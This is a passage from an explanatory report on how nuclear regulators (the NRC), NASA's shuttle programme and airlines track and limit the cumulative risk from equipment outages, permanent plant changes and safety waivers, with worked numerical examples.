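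The choice can greatly change the calculated risk. Suppose the rise of 100 in a million is based on the surviving pump failing one time in a hundred. If suspected bad grease raises that to one in twenty, the rise is roughly five times as large, and the permitted repair time falls from 30 days to about a week. If the plant takes extra compensating actions instead, the calculated rise stays at 100 in a million. Those actions may reduce the risk just as much, but no one has to calculate the reduction. NRC staff accept either course, reasoning that both make a common-cause failure less likely to matter.

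### Twelve outages in a year

Now suppose a plant takes the equipment from the worked example out for seven days every month. Each outage has an ICDP of

100 × 7/365 ≈ 1.9 in a million,

less than a fifth of the limit. Twelve of them leave the equipment out for 84 days and add about 23 in a million over the year. That is more than twice what a single outage may add, although no outage came near its limit.

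The per-outage limit can't prevent this, because the count restarts with each outage. Weglian compares cumulative thresholds to tanks that fill up, and notes that a plant needs a rule for emptying them. Some plants might reset the count every week to fit the work schedule, and others when risk falls close enough to the baseline. Under either rule, the twelve outages would appear as twelve yellow episodes. In the extreme case, twelve 30-day outages with brief gaps between them would add nearly 100 in a million. Other restrictions, such as plants' own limits on how long individual equipment may be unavailable, would probably apply well before that.

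NEI 06-09 fills part of the gap by requiring operators to check accumulated risk periodically. They record the risk of every equipment outage that exceeds its fixed time limit. At least once per refuelling cycle, and no more than 24 months apart, they convert the accumulated increase in core damage probability into a yearly average and compare it with a guideline of 10 in a million per year. They do the same for large early releases, with a guideline of 1 in a million per year. Both figures come from the NRC's guidance on permanent changes to reactors. The plant's total core damage frequency should also stay below 100 in a million per year. If the result exceeds a guideline, the operator must take corrective action to reduce future risk.

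This check is weaker than the fixed-ceiling budget described earlier. Under a strict yearly limit of 10 in a million, the plant could take five of its seven-day outages and would have to refuse or escalate the sixth. The periodic check may reveal the excess only after all twelve have happened. Averaging can also hide a bad year. A plant that added 16 in a million one year and 2 the next would average 9 and pass. The NRC's current inspection procedure brings the check closer to a strict yearly limit by having inspectors verify that the total stays within the guidance over a 52-week period.

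The check also leaves out every outage that ends within its fixed time. If the equipment in the example has a fixed time of seven days, none of the twelve outages counts, and the plant reports no added risk from them. If the fixed time is 72 hours, all twelve count. Even if the operator counts only the four extra days of each, the total is 13 in a million and fails the check. The omission makes sense if the purpose is to measure the risk that the new flexibility has added to the old rules, but the total does not cover the risk of all the plant's maintenance.

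A separate paragraph of the Maintenance Rule requires a broader review, in which operators assess how maintenance affected plant risk during each operating cycle. EPRI reported that plants often do this by adding the increase from each period of raised risk to the baseline, which would catch the twelve short outages. But this review also takes place after the fact, and EPRI described it as an indication of whether the programme was adequate.

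### How many plants track the total?

For its 2003 report, EPRI surveyed configuration risk management at 40 sites, 39 of them in the United States, with 60% of the country's reactors. All 40 sites used risk software while the reactor was running, and 88% used the current core damage frequency as their main measure. About 48% had some kind of monthly or yearly target for accumulated risk, but 85% set no thresholds for action based on cumulative risk, averages over time or duration. Seven plants had limits over a moving period, typically a week.

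Half the plants either put no limit on how long a green configuration could last or required no action during one. EPRI calculated that at a plant with a baseline of 10 in a million per year and a yellow threshold of 30, a configuration just below yellow would pass an ICDP of one in a million after about 18 days. Industry guidance calls for compensating actions at that ICDP. EPRI also stressed that plants rarely exceeded it in practice.

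The survey's percentages are more than twenty years old, and the 40% of American reactors that did not respond may have differed from those that did. Weglian reports that most American utilities are now moving to cumulative thresholds, which should correct the neglect of long, low-risk outages. These thresholds don't necessarily provide a yearly total, because a total that resets every week also counts as cumulative in his sense.

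EPRI's advice shows why a good yearly limit is hard to set. Some plants required each period's risk to be no higher than the plant's long-run average. EPRI considered this an acceptable goal but an unnecessarily strict limit. If no week may exceed the average, most weeks will fall below it, the average will drop at the next update, and the limit will tighten again. The limit can't keep tightening indefinitely, because maintenance can control only part of a plant's risk. EPRI preferred to set the limit at a small multiple of the average and to use smaller multiples for longer periods, perhaps several times the average for a week and at most twice the average for a quarter.

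It also warned that staff who are close to a yearly target might defer or alter maintenance just to keep the near-term figure down. In the twelve-outage example, a manager with little allowance left in November could keep the recorded risk down by leaving a worn bearing alone, because the ledger includes the risk of taking the pump apart but not the risk of running it until it breaks.

### What inspectors check

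The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), an inspection procedure that took effect on 1 September, calls for at least ten samples a year at single-reactor sites. For plants with calculated repair times, inspectors verify that equipment able to perform the missing safety function is still available. The procedure advises them to consider walking through the plant to look for equipment that isn't working though the model assumes it is. When an operator claims that an inoperable item still functions, inspectors check that the written reasons are credible.

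They also confirm that the model's baseline includes no maintenance. A plant like the one in EPRI's example has a CDF of 50 in a million per year when intact and 80 with average maintenance. A configuration that raises the CDF to 200 adds 150 relative to the intact plant, which allows 24 days for a repair. Measured from the average plant, the same configuration adds only 120, so using the wrong baseline would understate the added risk and extend the limit to 30 days.

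The procedure appears to contain an error. It gives 1 in 1 million as the ICDP threshold for both compensating actions and the repair deadline, while the model safety evaluation gives 1 in 100,000 for the deadline. The practical effect is probably small, because inspectors use the passage only to decide which repairs deserve less attention.

Until recently, inspectors did not routinely follow up on whether the risk model kept pace with the plant. The NRC set up a working group to address this gap, and the group made eight voluntary visits to plants with approved risk-informed programmes. It found that the plants were generally maintaining their models well enough, but that some relied heavily on informal contacts and the skill of individual engineers to learn about changes. Since the visits were voluntary, the NRC recorded the following as potential issues, and not as findings or violations:

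- One plant had modified a pump room so that it shared a drain with the room of another emergency pump. The flood model left out the possibility that the valves meant to keep water from passing between them might fail to close.
- Another had two backup generators whose controller required both to be running. The model counted one as sufficient, but omitted the chance that operators would fail to override the controller.
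- A third had last updated its equipment failure data in 2016. It had put its resources into introducing calculated repair times and another risk-based programme, and never assessed how the old data affected those repair times.

The NRC did not estimate how far any of these would have changed a repair deadline. But if, for example, an omitted failure means that CDF actually rises by 200 in a million per year instead of the 100 the model calculated, a 30-day repair adds 16 in a million instead of 8, and the operator passes the limit without knowing it. The periodic check can't detect the error because it adds up figures from the same model.

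In May 2026 the NRC added reviews of plants' risk models to its routine inspections. The September revision dropped the recommended fixed number of deeper reviews, and inspectors now do them when plant changes or other circumstances warrant it.

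## How do nuclear regulators keep small permanent changes from accumulating?

Unlike a repair, a permanent change to a reactor, such as testing a valve half as often, adds risk until someone reverses it. An operator may propose dozens of such changes over a reactor's life, often to avoid expensive requirements that contribute little to safety.

American operators usually need the NRC's approval for these changes, either as a licence amendment or as an exemption from a regulation. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes how operators may support a request with risk calculations. It limits each increase in risk, but relies mostly on tracking and judgement to control the total increase.

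### The five principles and the three regions

Under the guide, a proposed change should meet five principles:

- It complies with current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
- The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

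Only the fourth principle has numerical limits. The 1986 safety goals define acceptable risk as 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. Calculating the harm to people nearby requires an additional model, so the NRC uses core damage frequency as a stand-in for the risk of fatal cancer and the frequency of a large early release for the risk of early death.

To apply the limits, reviewers use a chart with the plant's total CDF on one axis and the proposed increase on the other. It has three regions:

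| Region | Increase in CDF (in a million per year) | Treatment of the request |
|---|---|---|
| III ("very small") | Below 1 | The NRC considers it whatever the total CDF |
| II | 1 to 10 | The NRC considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 100 |
| I | Above 10 | The NRC does not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower than those for core damage frequency (CDF), and a request has to satisfy both sets. A change that clearly lowers the CDF meets the fourth principle on that measure without further calculation.

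The NRC would consider a change that adds 4 in a million per year at a plant with a total of 60, but not at a plant with a total of 120. The plant at 120 could still propose a change that adds 0.9. However, if there are signs that a plant's total is considerably above 100, such as a partial analysis that already exceeds the guideline or a troubling operating history, the focus under the guide is on lowering the total.

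The NRC has chosen to allow only small increases in risk, although in theory it could let operators drop any measure that goes beyond adequate protection of the public and either does little to reduce risk or costs more than it is worth. It is stricter because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Reactors should therefore normally run with some safety margin, and each permanent change uses up a little of it.

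### Blurred boundaries

The NRC deliberately keeps the boundaries between the regions blurry because a PRA is an approximate model and the agency wants to keep its discretion. A calculated increase of 9.8, for example, is not meaningfully different from one of 10.2. An operator whose result falls in Region I can argue for treatment under Region II, for example because the calculation used pessimistic assumptions or left out a benefit. The operator should also check for harms the calculation left out, such as extra work for the control room.

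Regulators review a change more closely as the calculated risk nears a limit. An operator close to a limit, or slightly over it, should explain the cumulative impact of previous changes, the trend in the plant's core damage frequency (CDF), the benefit of the proposed change, and whether a version that adds less risk would be practical.

A sharp limit would reward an analyst for finding the assumption that moves a result from 1.02 to 0.98. Blurring the boundaries reduces that incentive, but it also lets reviewers give way a little each time, which is a familiar weakness of case-by-case review. The NRC doesn't extend this flexibility to programmes in which operators approve their own changes. If a result exceeds the guideline in one of these programmes, the operator may not treat the guideline as met, but can submit the change to the agency with additional information.

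### The 1997 dispute over very small increases

The exemption for very small increases came out of a disagreement over the draft guide. Under the draft, a plant above 100 in a million per year could propose only changes that reduced the risk or left it the same ("risk-neutral" changes). According to Callan's paper to the commissioners, NRC staff worried that they and the operators would spend a lot of effort on increases too small to estimate meaningfully, and the industry complained that the guideline was much stricter than the safety goals behind it and that many plants would fail it once they counted every cause of accidents.

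The industry also argued that the guideline would discourage plants from measuring their risk. Suppose a plant calculates a risk of 70 in a million per year from equipment failures while running, but has never analysed fires, earthquakes or shutdowns. If a fuller analysis adds 40, the total becomes 110 and the plant loses the right to propose increases, even though its actual risk has not changed. Any budget with a ceiling on total risk creates this incentive, and exempting very small increases only reduces it.

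The staff kept the guideline of 100 in a million per year, which the commissioners had approved for use in 1990, and considered two ways to treat plants above it. One was to keep the risk-neutral rule, which in theory would stop these plants from moving further above the guideline. Callan called this impractical because nobody could rule out that many apparently neutral changes were in fact tiny increases in risk. The other was to allow increases of less than 1 in a million per year, one per cent of the guideline, whatever the plant's total risk. The staff conceded that this would let plants above the guideline move further from it in very small steps.

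They recommended the second option, subject to the cumulative guideline and tracking mentioned earlier. If a plant appeared to exceed the guideline, its operator would also have to explain why it could not find a practical way to make the change while reducing risk.

The concession looks less damaging because plants could drift under either option. The risk-neutral rule would have recorded many changes as zero, some of them wrongly, whereas the exemption at least produces estimates that someone can add up. But the exemption also permits deliberate increases in risk, which may be larger than those the rule would have missed. The case for the exemption therefore depends heavily on the tracking.

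The current guide keeps the exemption, but its provisions on cumulative risk increases are weaker than the ones Callan described. The draft's fourth principle required that increases "and their cumulative effect" be small. The 2018 version of the principle omits those words, although the guide still states elsewhere that the decision process should track and consider cumulative effects. Neither the guide's numerical guidelines nor its section on cumulative risk caps the total of past increases.

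The NRC also removed the words "Track Cumulative Changes" from its chart for large early releases, as the Nuclear Energy Institute had suggested. Its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285* gives no reason for the change. The section on cumulative risk still covers both core damage and large early releases, so the practical effect is probably small.

### Fifty very small changes

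Suppose a reactor has a CDF of 80 in a million per year, or 8 in 100,000, which is comfortably below the guideline. Over the years its operator makes fifty permanent changes, each of which adds 0.9 in a million. All fifty qualify as very small. Together they add

50 × 0.9 = 45 in a million per year,

which takes the reactor to 125 in a million, or 12.5 in 100,000. The 22nd change leaves it at 99.8 and the 23rd takes it over the guideline. The remaining 27 changes each raise the risk of a plant that is already above 100.

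If the operator had requested all fifty changes at once, the increase of 45 would have fallen well inside Region I. If it had requested them in bundles of ten, each adding 9, the third bundle would have reached the guideline.

Fifty changes of this size would be unusual. They would take 25 years at two a year, many real changes lower the risk, and an increase of 0.9 is close enough to the boundary for the NRC to expect an account of previous changes. But ninety changes of 0.5 would also add 45, and they would attract less attention because each one would be further from the boundary.

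### What updating the model does

After the operator adds the first ten changes in the example to its PRA, the model gives a CDF of 89. The analyst then measures the eleventh change as an increase from 89 to 89.9.

Updating the risk model after each change keeps the total accurate. It also catches interactions, so if the eleventh change weakens a safeguard that the fourth relied on, the calculated increase will be larger than 0.9 in a million and may no longer count as very small. But each increase is measured from a higher starting point than the last, so the reviewer of the 23rd change sees a proposal to add 0.9 to a plant already at 99.8. Still, the permitted step is a fixed amount, so fifty very small changes can add at most 50 in a million, if the estimates are right.

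Updating the model also removes the changes it now includes from the list that operators submit with each request. If the operator in the example makes two changes a year and updates the model every year, the listed increases never total more than 1.8 in a million, even when the plant's risk is 45 in a million above where it started. Operators can choose whether to list past changes that reduced risk.

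The updated total can also hide the increases when the data improve. Suppose that over the same 25 years, better data on equipment failures lower the calculated CDF by 30. The model now gives 95, which may well be the plant's true risk, and the plant appears to have stayed below the guideline. But without the fifty changes the same model would give 50, so the changes have almost doubled the plant's risk. An operator who has to explain the cumulative impact of past changes could run today's model twice, once for the plant as it is and once with all the approved changes reversed. The difference includes interactions between the changes and is unaffected by improvements in the data between updates.

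It would also help with very small increases, which a PRA can barely resolve. If each of the fifty estimates is wrong by about 1 in a million in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the sum is off by only about √50, or 7, in a million. If every estimate is too low by 0.5 in a million because they share a mistaken assumption, the errors add up to 25 in a million. The second case is more worrying because all fifty estimates come from essentially the same model. Running the model twice removes the random noise but not the shared mistake.

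### Effects that the numbers miss

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) may miss some accumulation entirely. NRC staff are mainly concerned that changes affecting a large class of equipment could together cause more failures than expected, including common-cause failures. Suppose an operator starts testing two hundred similar valves half as often. The calculated increase in risk may be tiny if the model assumes that the valves will keep failing at their past rate. But if the more frequent tests had been catching slow corrosion, all two hundred could deteriorate together.

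The NRC's fifth principle calls for monitoring. The operator should watch the affected equipment closely enough to detect deterioration long before it becomes a safety problem, and should consider whether a fault in one component might affect similar ones elsewhere. When the effects of a change are more uncertain, the NRC expects the operator to phase it in more slowly. For example, an operator might first relax the tests on a tenth of the valves, to limit the damage if the estimate of those effects is wrong.

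Defence in depth can also erode gradually. The guide lists seven considerations for judging it, including the balance between layers of protection, the use of procedures as a substitute for hardware, and resistance to common-cause failures. During the 2017 consultation, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked whether small impacts on several of these could add up to a significant one. The NRC replied that they could, and revised the guide to require all seven to be judged together. So a reviewer could refuse a change that weakens four of them slightly, even if the calculated risk is acceptable and no single weakness is significant. But this judgement covers one proposed change at a time and does not include the cumulative effects of earlier changes on the same defences.

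### Combined requests

An operator can combine several changes into one request and have the NRC judge their net effect. The NRC can then approve a change that adds 8 in a million to the yearly risk alongside an improvement that removes 9. Combined requests can make a plant safer overall because they give the operator more reason to make the improvement.

Packages of changes also allow bad trades, so the NRC sets conditions to prevent them. The operator has to assess each change individually and the package as a whole. If any part increases risk, the package should not raise the risk from accident sequences that are already significant, turn minor ones into significant ones, or create significant new ones. The changes should normally be related, for example by affecting the same system or safety function, although the agency may accept unrelated ones.

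Operators also may not offset a higher risk from likely events with a lower risk from unlikely ones. In the guide's example, a lower risk from earthquakes cannot make up for a higher risk from steam generator tube ruptures, which are leaks between the reactor's cooling water and its steam system.

One good reason for this rule is that estimates for different kinds of accident are not equally reliable. Suppose a package adds 5 in a million per year to the plant's risk through tube ruptures and removes 6 by strengthening equipment against earthquakes, for an estimated net reduction of 1. If the earthquake model overstates the benefit by a factor of three, the earthquake improvements remove only 2 and the package raises risk by 3 in a million per year. The rule will sometimes block a trade that would have reduced risk, but that seems reasonable given how difficult it is to check the earthquake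 estimate.

An operator that later modifies part of an approved package of changes has to consider whether the rest is still acceptable. Otherwise it could get approval for a risky change by pairing it with an improvement, and then drop the improvement.

Packaging is voluntary, however, and can work against the operator when the increases are small. Five changes of 0.9 each count as very small if the operator submits them separately. Together they add 4.5, which puts them in Region II, where the plant's total must be below 100. A plant above that guideline therefore has a reason to submit them one at a time. The NRC's request for a list of recent changes offers some protection, because it lets a reviewer see the other four if the model doesn't yet include them.

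### Changes that operators approve themselves

Many changes never go through this process because 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on minimal changes described earlier, lets operators approve them without asking the regulator first or calculating the added risk. Regulatory Guide 1.174 does not cover these changes, and they do not appear on the list of submitted changes.

Small permanent changes should still enter the plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) when the operator next updates it. Until then, the model is slightly out of date. If an operator has made twenty such changes since the last update and each added 0.2 in a million per year to the plant's risk, the model's total is 4 in a million too low, so a plant that reports 97 in a million may actually be at 101. A change too subtle for the model to represent may never affect the total.

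The Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations (RIPE), which the NRC approved in January 2021, gives operators a streamlined review, between self-approval and a full review, for exemptions and licence amendments that have a minimal effect on safety. *Guidelines for Characterizing the Safety Impact of Issues* (Zoulis and Kichline, 2021) requires that the change add less than 0.1 in a million per year to the core damage frequency (CDF) and less than 0.01 in a million per year to the frequency of a large early release. A panel at the plant must also answer five questions about matters such as the likelihood of accidents, the reliability of equipment and staff, and defence in depth. The plant's total CDF, including the change, must remain below 100 in a million per year.

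That last condition is stricter than the one for an ordinary request, even though the increases are much smaller:

| Route | Who approves | Largest increase in CDF (in a million per year) | Check on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Operator | No figure; "minimal" | None required |
| RIPE | NRC, streamlined review | 0.1 | Must stay below 100 |
| Regulatory Guide 1.174, Region III | NRC | 1 | Tracking, but no fixed ceiling |
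| Regulatory Guide 1.174, Region II | NRC | 10 | Must be below 100 |

A plant at 80 would need two hundred RIPE changes of the largest size to reach the guideline. After that it could make no more RIPE changes, but it could still add risk through the fuller ordinary review, which allows changes up to ten times larger. This makes some sense if extra scrutiny can substitute for a hard limit, though it gives up the certainty that a limit provides.

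RIPE can also allow a breach of requirements to remain when fixing it would bring little safety benefit. In such cases, Zoulis and Kichline measure the added risk relative to a plant that fully complies with its licence. Suppose a fire barrier has been missing for ten years and its absence adds 0.08 in a million per year to the plant's risk. This method correctly counts that 0.08 as an increase, whereas a comparison with the plant's current condition would show none. For requests that don't involve a breach, the comparison is with the current plant, so the baseline can still drift.

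Operators also can't use compensating measures to reduce the calculated increase in risk. If an operator permanently disables an automatic interlock, for example, it may have to add a manual check to its procedures, but the ledger still records the full risk of losing the interlock. The process is less strict about radiation doses. It counts an increase of up to 10% in the dose from a serious accident as minimal, because small changes in the analyst's inputs could change the calculated dose by as much. This is fair for a single change, but a series of such increases could compound in the way described earlier.

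Plants can use RIPE only if they have an acceptable PRA, which they can demonstrate through an approved programme such as the one for calculated repair times described in the previous section. They cannot use it to change technical specifications or for matters that a PRA cannot assess directly, such as security and emergency planning.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

On 11 June 2026 the NRC published Regulatory Guide 1.261, which accepts an industry method as an alternative to the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 for deciding which changes plants may make without its prior approval. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026), some plants licensed under newer industry guidance will base more of their safety case on a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and the older criteria may not fit them well. Their operators would need to request exemptions to use the alternative.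 If the new evaluations give a number for each change, the changes that plants approve themselves could be easier to add up.

On 1 July, the NRC (2026) proposed what it called its most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades. The 553-page proposal (Patel, 2026) would introduce more flexible and risk-informed requirements at nearly every stage of a plant's life. It responds to an executive order on speeding up licensing, and the NRC acknowledges that some of the changes had not previously been priorities. Public comments closed on 31 August. If the final rule lets operators replace more fixed requirements with risk calculations, they will probably propose more permanent changes, and the lack of a limit on their combined risk will matter more.

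NRC reviewers would then have to do more to notice accumulation, and the agency is losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes above-normal attrition and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". Blurred boundaries and trend monitoring depend on experienced staff, who may remember what a plant has already received permission to do. A written total, measured from a fixed starting point, would remain available after they left.

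## How have spaceflight and aviation kept track of waivers?

Reactor operators can estimate how much risk an outage adds because they have a risk model of the whole plant. The space shuttle programme had no quantitative risk database of that scope, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew that February. NASA instead kept a list of waivers, which grew into the thousands. Airlines also fly with exceptions in force, but with deadlines for repairs.

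### The Critical Items List

For each piece of the shuttle's flight hardware, NASA's engineers listed the ways it could fail and the worst result of each failure. If the worst result was the loss of the vehicle or of a life, the item was Criticality 1, or 1R if it had a backup. Criticality 2 items could cause the loss of the mission but not of the crew. The items in these categories made up the Critical Items List.

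NASA policy was not to fly with such items, but no shuttle could fly without them. For each one that stayed, engineers wrote a retention rationale, an argument for keeping the part as it was. It described the tests, inspections, operating procedures and launch rules that made the failure unlikely, and managers relied on it when deciding whether to waive the policy.

Unlike the permission to run a reactor on one pump, a waiver of this kind does not involve a broken part. Suppose a single valve controls the fuel to an engine, and the vehicle is lost if the valve jams. The valve may work on every flight, but it needs a waiver because it has no backup. Since there is nothing to repair, the waiver lasts until someone redesigns the part or stops flying it.

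After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA directed its engineers to re-examine every critical item and resubmit the Criticality 1 and 1R waivers for approval. Items that failed the review had to be redesigned. The National Research Council, which audited this work, found little emphasis on creative ways to eliminate failure modes. It also noted that the analyses covered single failures much more thoroughly than combinations of failures in different parts of the vehicle.

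### What the Columbia investigators found

By 2003 the list held 5,396 hazards. Of these, 4,222 were Criticality 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of those had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers, over 1,100, had gone ten years without review. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took this as a sign that NASA was not aggressively monitoring changes in risk. For example, a waiver's rationale from 1990 might depend on an inspection that a contractor had since stopped doing.

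The waiver section of NASA's problem database was also of little use to anyone but the most expert users. Before Columbia, NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring erosion before Challenger. The database included foam strikes only if managers declared them in-flight anomalies, so the full trend was not visible.

Nobody was responsible for the total either. The Board found that no office in the programme had the job of assessing risk above the subsystem level. Boeing did the hazard analysis, and from 2001 the programme no longer required that analysis to consider the shuttle as a whole. Two waivers in different subsystems could therefore weaken the protection against the same hazard without either review showing it, as in the earlier example of two waived safeguards.

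### Who should grant waivers?

The shuttle programme set its own technical requirements and could waive them, and its managers were also responsible for cost and schedule. The programme paid for much of the safety staff's work. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, so he was assessing his own activities.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. A SUBSAFE programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from two other organisations, one with final authority over the requirements and one that verifies compliance. SUBSAFE grants few waivers. Its quantitative safety assessments are deterministic, meaning engineers check a design against set conditions without estimating how often it will fail. So the Navy seems to keep exceptions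 rare without estimating how much risk each one adds.

The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with the sole power to waive technical standards. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for *Flight International*.

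The National Research Council had taken a different view fifteen years earlier. It held that line managers must own the risk, because only they can weigh the ways of reducing it against the programme's goals. Safety staff should assess the risk and check that managers had done what they promised, and someone independent should evaluate each rationale. This view has some merit, because a manager who accepts a dangerous valve can also pay for a better one, whereas an outside authority can only refuse. But a manager with a launch date will often find a waiver easier than a redesign, and several review groups found that NASA tended to choose waivers. The Council's arrangement therefore needs an independent check strong enough to resist schedule pressure, and on the Board's evidence NASA never had one.

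NASA's response fell somewhere in between. Morring (2005) reported in *Backstop* that the agency had made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, responsible for setting requirements and granting waivers. The chief engineer, Rex Geveden, told SpaceNews that the shuttle office had previously owned the requirements and "also evaluated itself on them". But under NASA's *Implementation Plan for Space Shuttle Return to Flight and Beyond* (2007), the programme manager has authority to approve waivers, with the technical authority's concurrence.

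Concurrence amounts to a veto, which is weaker than the sole power the Board wanted, because someone with a veto has to find grounds for objecting to a decision the programme already wants to make. The Board had criticised a similar burden during Columbia's last flight, when engineers had to show that there was a safety problem before they could get images of the damaged wing, but needed the images to show it.

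An independent authority could still let waivers accumulate by approving three thousand of them one at a time, each for a sound reason. That is presumably why the Board also wanted it to analyse trends and risk at the subsystem, vehicle and enterprise levels.

### From 6,000 waivers to 500

Before the shuttle flew again, NASA reviewed all its waivers. The total fell from nearly 6,000 to about 500, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005), in the newspaper *Florida Today*. Many of the removed waivers covered parts that no longer flew or that NASA had since redesigned, and some were duplicates.

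The published counts differ a lot, partly because they count different things:

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3,233 | Waivers for Criticality 1 and 1R items, 2003 | Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
| 1,672 | Waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems when Columbia launched | Kelly |
| Nearly 6,000 | All waivers of shuttle requirements before the review | Kelly |
| About 500 | All waivers left in June 2005 | Kelly |
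| About 300 | Waivers carried by the shuttle Discovery, April 2005 | Morring |
| 650 | The "original set" in NASA's account of its review | NASA |

The newspaper's own figure is 1,672, which Kelly describes as twice the number in force when Challenger was lost. It should cover roughly the same waivers as the Board's 3,233. The newspaper and the Board may have used different methods to count a problem that affected several parts, but neither explains the gap.

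The review's instructions asked engineers to do more than eliminate waivers. Engineers had to check that small increases in risk had not built up over the shuttle's lifetime, and to justify again any item that kept departing from its original design or departed further each time. NASA also told them that several waivers of one requirement might mean that the requirement needed revising. This is sensible if the requirement was wrong, but it is also an easy way to reduce the number of waivers, since a looser requirement makes them unnecessary without any change to the hardware.

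About half of the 650 waivers concerned electromagnetic interference, electrical noise from one device that disturbs another. Most of these were obsolete. For future hardware of this kind, NASA had a specialist panel review every item and submit for approval only those that increased risk. This keeps trivial cases away from senior managers, but it also means that only risks above the panel's threshold are added up.

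### What a count shows and hides

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that risk, "as represented by" the number of critical items and waivers, had grown substantially. The review of 2003 to 2005 lowered that measure by about 90%, though much of the review consisted of deleting records of parts that no longer flew. Removing these and duplicate records helped managers see the remaining problems more clearly, but it didn't strengthen any hardware.

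The doubling since Challenger is doubtful evidence for the same reason. In 1988 the National Research Council noted that the number of Criticality 1 and 1R items had risen substantially since the accident, because NASA had changed its classification rules and re-examined the whole vehicle. Kelly reports that most of the waivers in effect in 2003 dated from the post-Challenger review. So much of the increase probably came from examining the same hardware more closely.

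The number of waived items is also a poor measure of total risk. Suppose each of the 3,233 items had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the shuttle on a given flight, independently of the others. The chance of losing the vehicle to one of them would be about 0.3%, or 1 in 310. If the chance for each item were one in 100,000, the total would be about 3.2%, or 1 in 31. Many engineers would struggle to tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-100,000 chance for a single valve.

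The count also doesn't separate the waivers that matter from those that don't. A Board member told TIME (2003) that many waivers are legitimate and every launch will have some, but others are "things you've learned to live with". According to Kelly, one type of problem could produce hundreds of separate waivers. The count may also have left out some hardware, because NASA's rules had exempted certain seals and primary structures from the failure analysis used to compile the list. NASA reconsidered those exemptions before flights resumed.

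Still, a count is useful because a large one shows that managers can't know what they have accepted. If reviewing one waiver takes two hours, reviewing 3,233 takes one person more than three working years. The age of each waiver is also easy to record, and NASA could have started its review with those that had gone unreviewed for ten years.

### Limits on the total risk

NASA adopted a form of cumulative limit in 2003. Its new rules for crewed spacecraft required each programme to set an acceptable probability of bringing crews home safely across all the missions planned for the programme's life. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board explained that a 99% chance of safe return might be acceptable for one mission beyond Earth orbit, but that the chance should be closer to 99.99% for a reusable vehicle making 100 or more flights near Earth.

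The arithmetic is the same as for the fifty small additions. If each flight has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance of 100 safe flights in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.99% per flight, it is about 99%. The risk allowance covers the whole programme, so it never resets.

Such a limit also changes which safety measures look worthwhile. The Board pointed out that an escape system adds weight, which may reduce the payload and so require more missions. Suppose a programme needs 100 flights at a risk of 1 in 1,000 each, and an escape system would lower the risk to 0.9 in 1,000 but raise the number of flights to 120. The expected number of lost crews would rise from 0.100 to 0.108, yet a reviewer who considered only the risk per flight would approve the change. It was unclear how far the 2003 rules would apply to the shuttle, because a NASA council could decide whether they covered existing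 programmes.

NASA's general risk management rules, NPR 8000.4, now distinguish individual risks from aggregate risk, which is the combined risk to an objective from all significant contributors. For a crewed mission, that could be the probability of losing the crew from any cause. The agency's 2011 *System Safety Handbook* applies the same idea to design. A project sets a minimum tolerable level of safety for the whole system, shows that the design meets it, and then keeps reducing risk where practicable.

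An aggregate risk limit works as a budget only if someone subtracts each waiver's added risk from the amount remaining. NASA's limit for commercial capsules flying to the space station is a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew, or about 3,704 in a million. If analysts estimate a capsule's risk at 1 in 300, or 3,333 in a million, it is about 370 in a million below the limit. The capsule could take three waivers that each add 100 in a million, but a fourth would put it over. A project that checks the total only at major reviews might grant all four before noticing.

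The total is also only as reliable as its least understood part. In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule leaked helium and lost several thrusters on its way to the station, and NASA brought it back without its crew because engineers could not predict well enough how the thrusters would behave on the return. Without a reliable estimate of the thruster risk, comparing the total with 1 in 270 would not have shown whether the capsule was safe enough to carry them.

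The risk from even a well-studied hazard is hard to estimate. After Columbia, NASA ran more than a billion simulated cases of debris breaking off and hitting the shuttle, and estimated probabilities for the worst ones. On the first flight afterwards, in 2005, a piece of foam came off in a way the assessment had not included. NASA then increased the foam cases it analysed from four to thirty, and the failure modes from four to seven. Few of the 3,233 waivers could have received nearly this much analysis.

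### The minimum equipment list

Airlines deal mostly with broken parts and have a simpler system. For each type of airliner, the regulator approves a master list of items that may be out of order at departure. Each airline then writes its own minimum equipment list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser. Any equipment needed for safe flight that isn't on the list must work. Unlike the Critical Items List, which covered parts whose failure could kill, the minimum equipment list covers parts that an airline can do without for a while.

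Most entries come with conditions. Mechanics may have to lock a valve shut, or the crew may have to fly lower or avoid icing. They also come with a deadline, and the American system has four categories:

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | As stated in the entry |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

The day the crew or mechanics record the fault does not count toward the deadline. Authorised airlines can extend B and C deadlines themselves, but they have to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, within a day. They can't do this for A or D deadlines. If the deadline passes, the aircraft can't fly until the fault is repaired.

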